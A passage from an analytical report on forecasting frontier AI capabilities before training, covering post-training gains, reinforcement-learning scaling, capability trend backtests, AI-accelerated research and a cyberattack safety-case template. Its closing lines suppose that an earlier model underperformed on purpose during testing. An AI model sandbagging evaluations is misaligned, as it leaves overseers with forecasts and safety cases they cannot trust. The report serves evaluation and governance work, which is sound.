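Fine-tuning has given a two- to fourfold lead in compute, and a run with ten times the compute of a developer's last model is well beyond that. The developer could repeat the fine-tuning on checkpoints of the new run. If a skill behaved like GSM8K, a check at about a quarter of the planned compute could cover the rest of the run. If it behaved like CommonsenseQA, the developer would need another check just past the halfway point. The developer can't know beforehand which one a dangerous skill will resemble, so it should plan for the shorter warning.

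## How much can training and tools after pretraining change the forecast?

A scaling law can predict the loss of a base model, but people rarely use that model unchanged. Developers train it further with reinforcement learning, let it write out long reasoning before it answers, and connect it to tools. A loss forecast covers none of this. Mowshowitz therefore thinks loss leaves out at least half of what matters. He interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's pretraining in 2023 would have missed most of the improvement.

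### What each stage adds

Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the tools and software around the model) lets it apply the knowledge. Pachocki similarly says that the many techniques in modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from pretraining. But a model that can't access what it knows will fail a test, so post-training and the harness can determine whether it crosses a capability threshold.

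Reinforcement learning has the model attempt problems and makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. In a common version, the model tries each problem 16 times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore builds largely on what the model can already do occasionally.

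Researchers disagree about whether it can go further. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two public models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models then solved more mathematics problems when given one attempt at each, but often fewer when given 1,024. Training had apparently made them rely more on some methods and less on others. On BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the models rarely succeeded before reinforcement learning, the larger model improved on both measures. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

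The mathematics results suggest that giving a base model a thousand attempts at a dangerous task would sometimes set an upper limit on what it could do after reinforcement learning. BoxNet is a counterexample, and inability arguments are about tasks like it, where the base model almost always fails. Cheng and colleagues point out that the model could have improved on BoxNet without inventing anything, since training can also amplify methods it used very rarely. This makes little difference to a reviewer, because the model became more capable either way.

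Longer written reasoning adds capability at run time by letting the model try alternatives and check its steps. Its effect is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because a base model gains little from writing more until training has taught it to use the extra text. Tools and scaffolding can then greatly improve performance without changing the model's weights, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo on tasks involving software flaws.

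### Gains expressed as training compute

Different techniques help with different tasks, which makes their effects hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. If giving a model a web browser raises its score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the browser has a gain of 5.

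"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews published results for five types of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. For most of the enhancements, matching the improvement on the relevant benchmark through training alone would take more than 5 times as much compute, and for some it would take more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

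These numbers predate reasoning models and shouldn't serve as current estimates. They also depend on the benchmark, and the gains from two techniques may not multiply when a developer uses both. But a gain equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much compute is about as large as the whole increase in compute that a developer might ask a reviewer to approve.

Toby Ord's later figures allow a rough estimate of how much training compute reasoning can substitute for. Ord found that most of the initial gain from reasoning models came from their ability to use much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. Ord also cites estimates that using 1,000 times more compute at run time has about the same effect as using 100 times more in training. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, reasoning 30 times longer has roughly the same effect as using ten times the training compute.

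### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest evidence that a loss forecast can miss these gains is a comparison Kaplan made in a December 2026 reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved capability while barely changing loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures.

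| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's but scores only 10 points higher.

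A forecaster who drew a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and knew o3's loss exactly would have predicted a score of about 128 for o3, which is 21 points too low. Two models make a crude trend, but more models of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because their scores wouldn't have shown what reinforcement learning was going to add.

The same effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

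The scores are on a scale that oaoage labels AECI, so they may not match Epoch AI's own index exactly. The tokenizer change that complicates OpenAI's loss series shouldn't matter much here, since it happened with GPT-4o and the other models came later. A more important limitation is that the comparison doesn't separate what o3 learned in post-training from what it gained by reasoning for longer. The distinction matters to a reviewer because the developer decides how much reinforcement learning to do, but a user may be able to pay for longer reasoning.

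### A lower loss without a jump in scores

The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the Epoch and METR indices showed no break in trend. Techkoll reports that METR had some reason to expect a break, because METR thinks loss is probably linked to at least some aspects of intelligence.

In a note of 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered the tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the text they write before answering. This explanation also relies on the fact that both indices let models use this text flexibly.

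Suppose a new model's score rises by 10 points, 2 from a better base and 8 from better use of its output. Its successor's score rises by another 10, 8 from a better base and 2 from better use of its output. The loss barely moves for the new model but drops sharply for its successor, so someone watching only the loss would see a sudden acceleration, even though the score rose steadily.

This is still a hypothesis, and it appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series described as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". One way to test it is to make every model answer within the same small number of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the break should then show up more clearly in the scores.

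If the hypothesis holds, a developer with a much better base model and steady benchmark scores may not yet have got the most out of that model. Later post-training could then raise its scores quickly, with no new pretraining run to review.

### Can developers forecast reinforcement learning?

If reinforcement learning followed a scaling law of its own, a developer could add its effect to the pretraining forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip.) They fitted an S-shaped curve:

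R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R would approach with unlimited compute. Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply R rises. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice Cₘ and 94% at four times Cₘ.

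For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted it to 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. The real results followed the predicted curves closely in both cases. When the researchers repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points in either direction.

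This is good evidence that a well-designed run behaves predictably, but these extrapolations cover factors of only 2 and 2.8. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A developer that assumed the same amount of post-training as last time would have badly underestimated it.

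A bigger problem for a safety case written before pretraining is that each forecast relied on the early part of the same reinforcement learning run, which can't start until the developer has a pretrained model. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that also covers pretraining compute and model size, and Cheng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that have begun to connect these variables.

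The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones. A forecast based on last year's method could therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to compute.

Finally, the curve predicts success on the kind of task the model trains on. The researchers set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems, trained on the rest and forecast the model's score on those 1,000. They also saw steady improvement on a separate mathematics competition, but they did not try to forecast other skills. In some runs with small batches, scores on other tests stalled while the score on the held-out problems kept rising.

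Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts of other skills. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended the runs to step 350, which used nearly twice the compute. The forecasts worked well for mathematics and for average scores but were less reliable for coding and planning. Success in the training domain also didn't reliably predict results in other domains. The two models were trained on the same mathematics problems, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests.

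A developer is unlikely to train a model on building biological weapons, but will train it on mathematics, programming and office work. The reviewer will want to know how this training affects the model's skill at building biological weapons, and these results offer little basis for predicting that.

Even the choice of curve is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the run that used only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems levelled off like the S-curve. A developer relying on the S-curve could therefore expect a plateau that doesn't arrive, and dangerously underestimate the model's capabilities.

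### Ord's argument about cost

Ord has argued that scaling up reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to matter much. He bases this on charts that OpenAI released with o1. By his reading, using 100 times more compute at run time raised scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more compute, and matching the effect of 100 times more pretraining compute might take a million times more.

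Part of the reason is that the model gets little information from each attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord considers software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A model might write a million tokens on one of these tasks and receive only a pass or fail result, which is at most one bit of information. In pretraining, it learns something from every token.

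At first, reinforcement learning still offered gains for little extra compute because developers were using so little for it. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading companies were close to this point and that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over.

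That argument covers only compute with existing methods, so a reviewer can't rely on the developer's budget for even a rough upper limit on gains from post-training. Better methods or a better base model can get more from the same budget. Khatri and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Errors in the forecast can therefore compound, because a base model that turns out stronger than expected may also gain more from post-training.

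The timing of gains has also differed between companies. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024 but Anthropic's only in late 2025. If so, one company could still be making easy gains after another had used them up.

Ord also expected slower progress from compute because pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen quickly. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the view that recent gains depend on ever-higher spending on running models. A commenter on the post proposes checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

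### What the safety case has to specify

A developer can't forecast a finished system's capabilities without saying what it plans to do after pretraining. The safety case should therefore state how much reinforcement learning the developer will do, on what kinds of task, and with which method. It should also state how long the model may reason and which tools it will have. A compute budget alone isn't enough, since the precision change in the experiment above raised the ceiling by 9 points.

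The kinds of task used in training matter because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A plan to train heavily on finding software flaws should worry someone reviewing a safety argument about cyberattacks more than the same amount of training on essay writing.

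Approving a model on its pretraining forecast, without reviewing post-training, could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Kaplan objects to limits on loss partly because they would have this effect and reinforcement learning has its own safety problems. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes the related point that legislation has largely assumed bigger pretraining runs are the path to more capable AI.

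If the developer won't commit to a plan, it has to add an allowance to its forecast. Suppose it forecasts a score of 20% on a dangerous-skill test, the capability threshold is 50%, and scores follow the formula from Krajewski and colleagues, with each tenfold increase in compute halving the negative logarithm of the score. An enhancement equivalent to 5 times the training compute would raise the score to 37%, and one equivalent to 20 times would raise it to 52%. The safety argument would still hold with a typical enhancement from the 2023 survey but fail with one of the best.

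A reviewer could reduce the guesswork by approving pretraining and later training separately. After pretraining, the developer can test the base model, fine-tune it and run a short trial of reinforcement learning before asking for approval to train it further. The safety case for pretraining would still have to cover what a thief or a careless employee could do with the base model, but it wouldn't have to predict every later improvement by the developer.

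Approval also has to cover improvements that other people make. Users of a released model can write better prompts, build new scaffolding and retry failed attempts, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. Davidson and colleagues warned that governing such enhancements may be difficult because many actors could make them. A developer that keeps control of the weights can monitor use, restrict access and reopen the safety case when a new technique appears. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, so its allowance has to cover techniques not yet invented.

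The score also depends on how much an attacker can spend. On the o1 chart, extra run-time computing power alone raised the score from 20% to 80%, so a single forecast score could look safe for an ordinary user but be far too low for a well-funded group. The developer should forecast scores at several levels of spending and say which levels it thinks a realistic attacker could afford.

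## How well have extrapolated capability trends held up?

A forecaster can avoid predicting the effect of post-training separately by extrapolating from the scores of released models. Those models have already been through reinforcement learning and other post-training, so the trend in their scores includes the usual gains. This is the outsider's extrapolation over calendar time, and it assumes that developers will keep improving their models at about the same rate.

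In a risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR extrapolated capability trends to put an upper bound on the risks from further development over the next six months. The bound is valid only if no trend breaks during that time, so its usefulness depends on how often trends break.

### Observational scaling laws

Fitting an ordinary scaling law requires a family of models trained with the same recipe, and most public families have only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 public models from many families.

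"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models on standard tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, to find a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. A model's general ability can therefore be summarized in one number, or at most three, with little loss of information about these tests.

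If S is that number, the method uses two equations:

S = θ · ln C + ν

ln(E / (1 − E)) = β · S + α

C is training compute, and E is the error rate on the harder test being forecast. θ and ν differ between model families because some training recipes produce more capable models with the same compute. β and α depend only on the test, so data from every family can be used to estimate them. The transformation on the left-hand side of the second equation turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line.

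The first equation fitted well within each family. Ruan and colleagues used the second, with data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents, and reported a precise match. They also predicted some supposedly emergent skills using models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

This helps less before training, because a forecaster normally gets S from a model's test scores, and an untrained model has none. The developer could instead estimate S from the planned compute, using θ and ν from its last family of models, but that would leave out any improvement in the training recipe, so the forecast would tend to be too low.

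### Six methods and their predictions for 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast the best score any model will have reached by a given date. Each starts from either training compute or release date. Two predict the test score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either Ruan's first combination of scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

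For the backtest, the team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors on frontier models, in percentage points, with large misses weighted more heavily:

| Route to the test score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
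| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through Ruan's first combination | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Even the best method was typically off by 8 points, and some forecasts reached only about two months ahead. Release date was a better predictor than compute on two of the three routes. The team suspects this is because release date reflects both growing compute and improving methods.

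They then used release dates and Elo ratings to predict agent scores for January 2026 with a simple scaffold and, where they had the data, with the best public one. The scaffold can make a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87% with the best scaffold. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% when it announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about 6 points too high, which is the safe direction for an error. With a simple scaffold, the forecast was 54%, but the same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for agents with only a command line. The two simple setups aren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

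The forecast was also too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that is more relevant to a safety case. The team predicted a score of 66% with the best scaffold. Anthropic had reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by autumn 2025, with ten attempts at each challenge, and close to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with thirty. The extra attempts raised those scores, but attackers can also retry. The team had expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026, so with thirty attempts allowed, a model passed 90% before the interval began.

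Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their curves to models from before the move to reasoning models, and had warned that faster progress than they forecast was a real possibility. Their third prediction, a score of 0.73 on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, is hard to check because METR has since folded those tasks into a larger set that it scores differently.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

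A single benchmark makes a poor long-run record, because its scores have a floor and a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI has explained the arithmetic for a mathematics index that it built for comparison with the ECI:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers such a question correctly half the time. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided enough other models link those tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

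Epoch AI finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the scores and release dates of every model that set a record when it came out. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models released from September 2024 to June 2026, compared with 6 points a year across the ten record-setters without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

A forecast based on the slower line would have been too low almost immediately. The line gives a score of about 134 for mid-December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored nearly 143. Even this comparison is generous to the forecast, because Epoch fitted the slower line partly to models that came out after o1.

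The date of the break is also uncertain, since two sensible methods give different answers even with hindsight. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for the point where the overall slope changed and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

### Time horizons

METR measures progress in human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time an expert needs for a task is a good predictor of whether a model can do it. METR now uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them, records how long they take, and has each model try every task six times. It then fits a curve of this kind to the results:

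P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, but after adding more tasks and newer models, it estimated a doubling time of about four months for the period since 2024. At that faster rate, horizons grow by a factor of 8 in a year instead of 3.3, so a forecast from the original trend would have been too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 6 after two.

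In April 2026, Epoch tested how much of this record holds under a different statistical method. It fitted eight types of curve to the time horizons and to three other measures, including the ECI. It then used each curve to predict results up to six months beyond the data used to fit it, and repeated this with four ways of choosing and spacing the data points.

The acceleration held up for time horizons, the ECI and the mathematics index. For all three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Epoch took the logarithm of time horizons first, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. The exact growth rate is uncertain, because several curves that bend upwards predicted each measure about equally well. Those curves give similar forecasts for the next few months but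 very different ones for several years ahead.

The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such settings. The measure also had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend.

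METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the trend is very similar at 80% success instead of 50%, and that other kinds of task show similar exponential growth from different starting levels. The growth trend is thus fairly robust, but the estimated horizon of any one model is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate of about 12 hours was roughly double the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same day, yet GPT-5.3-Codex scores slightly higher on the ECI.

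Whether a model has broken the trend can also depend on the success rate used. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success and about on it at 80%.

The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 and warned in May that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

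The horizon also can't serve in an inability argument as an upper limit on the length of tasks a model can complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer who knows only the horizon can't tell which of these groups a dangerous task would fall into.

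### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

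In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026) estimates the new trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year. A forecast that extended the old trend from October 2025 would then have been about 14 points too low a year later.

Well-informed people also underestimated the change. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

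The next forecast depends on what is causing the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI doing research accounts for about 80% of it, though METR thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' work would have to speed up to double the pace of capability progress. Progress comes from both compute and better methods, so doubling its pace without faster compute growth would require finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally in finding them, the work would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about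 ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally estimate about 12. If Cotra is right, better models will speed up research further, and even a trend line with the new, steeper slope will soon underestimate capabilities.

A less dramatic explanation, which nostalgebraist suggests, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. That fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since one company catching up raises its own slope more than the overall slope. But METR says the difference could also have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

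The apparent acceleration could also be partly a single jump. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, called Mythos, in 2026, and the data on public models alone could be fitted with one step up at Mythos and no change of slope. Mowshowitz points out that METR's data on unreleased models rule out a jump as the full explanation. dprkay gets a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

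Outsiders can't settle this from what is public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Choosing one slope on that basis would be hard to justify, so a developer in Anthropic's position should give a forecast under each interpretation, including the one in which progress keeps accelerating.

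Even the starting point of a forecast can be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Large changes behind a steady index

A forecaster could predict a model's ECI score well and still be surprised by what the model can do. In Epoch's figures for November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. That five-point gap is about four months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

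The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3%, nearly double GPT-6 Astra's score of about 21%.

A forecaster who knew Fable 5.2's exact ECI score, 174, could still have underestimated its result on the Remote Labor Index by about 8 percentage points. The best agent on the index scored 2.5% in October 2025, when the highest ECI score was about 150. An S-curve through that point and GPT-6 Astra's result gives about 33% at an ECI of 174. The curve is rough because it uses only two points, and the best agent in 2025 may not have used the model with the highest ECI, but the forecaster would have had little other data.

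Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Over the same eight months, the best ECI score rose by about 15 points, roughly as much as the earlier trend would predict for a full year. Nobody could have predicted the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from the ECI trend, and in March there was no ARC-AGI-3 trend to extrapolate.

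Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A straight line on the ECI is therefore partly a result of how Epoch built the scale. For an inability argument, the reviewer needs to know how much a 5-point rise improves the dangerous skill, which may range from very little to a great deal depending on the starting score.

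### Errors about six months ahead

Epoch publishes enough data to test how well a simple trend line would have predicted later scores. The first five forecasts below come from straight lines fitted to the ECI scores of record-setting reasoning models released no later than the model in the first column. Each forecast is for the score of the record-setter released closest to six months after that model. The last row uses Epoch's own line, fitted to models released up to June 2026.

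| Last model in the fit | Model predicted | Forecast | Actual score | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.5 | 155.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 158.5 | 161.7 | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 160.1 | 162.5 | +2.4 |
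| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 160.7 | 162.5 | +1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 167.9 | 174 | +6.1 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at the trend rate, which is quite good for such a simple method. But the last four were all too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety case, and the final one had the largest error despite having the shortest lead time. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that date was about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of it.

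Forecasts that looked only one record-setting model ahead were more accurate. For the eight models from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the same method was off by 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.9 for assuming that the record would not change. But those models came out an average of six or seven weeks apart, and a developer seeking approval for a frontier training run has to forecast considerably further ahead.

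These errors are probably smaller than a forecaster would have made at the time. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, so the table uses better data than anyone had then. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5. All but the last row come from a period when one straight line fitted well. The slower line missed o1 by more than 8 points, so a developer that backtests only on models since o1 will report errors that exclude the last big break in the trend.

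## When does a forecast score show that a model cannot do a dangerous task?

A developer that can predict its next model's test scores to within a few points still has to show that a model with those scores couldn't do the dangerous task. A low score supports that conclusion only if any model that could do the task would also pass the test, and only if the passing mark reflects what a real attacker needs.

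### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full safety argument about cyberattacks for a finished model. It starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides that claim into narrower ones until test results can support each of them. It also lists "defeaters", ways a claim could be false despite the evidence for it.

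They first separate conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel ones. Because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. The defeaters are that harm might come too fast for these measures to prevent it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

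For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The developer claims that the model would give this person less help in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure than a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of experience could. The developer has to test only the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

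The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the model must retrieve a piece of text hidden in a computer system, so a program can grade the result. To set the passing score, the developer gives the same challenges to people with different levels of skill. The developer then has to argue that success on the challenges predicts success in real attacks, and that it didn't choose challenges its model happens to be bad at.

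The developer then tests the model working alone, with some human guidance, or as a person's assistant, and reports that it stayed below the passing mark. Finally, the developer claims that its testers got as much ability out of the model as the attacker could. For a sophisticated attacker, this means trying the best known prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. This may still not be enough, because a government could fine-tune the model on a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest compensating with a stricter passing mark.

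### The same argument before training

Here is what happens to each claim when the model doesn't exist yet.

| Claim about a finished model | Before training |
|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack | Survives, since it is true by definition |
| The developer has listed the easiest routes to serious harm | Survives in a weaker form, because the list must cover abilities that no model has shown |
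| A model that fails the challenges couldn't help with a real attack | Survives in a weaker form, because the evidence comes from less capable models |
| The passing mark matches a real apprentice's skill | Survives, because the developer can test people now |
| The model scores below the passing mark | Becomes a forecast |
| Testers brought out as much ability as an attacker could | Cannot be made, because there is no model to prompt or fine-tune |
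| The developer would notice novel attacks and respond in time | Becomes a promise |

A developer can do much of this work before the training run by writing the challenges, testing people on them and publishing the passing mark. Publishing the mark before anyone knows how the model will score makes it harder to adjust afterwards.

A safety case also needs a forecast of how many attempts the attacker's budget will buy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Fable 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. At that rate, the data analyst's $1,000 would buy about twice as many attempts.

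The developer can replace the elicitation claim with evidence that it tested its earlier models thoroughly, plus an allowance for better techniques. If an earlier model underperformed on purpose, the forecast for its successor would be too low.

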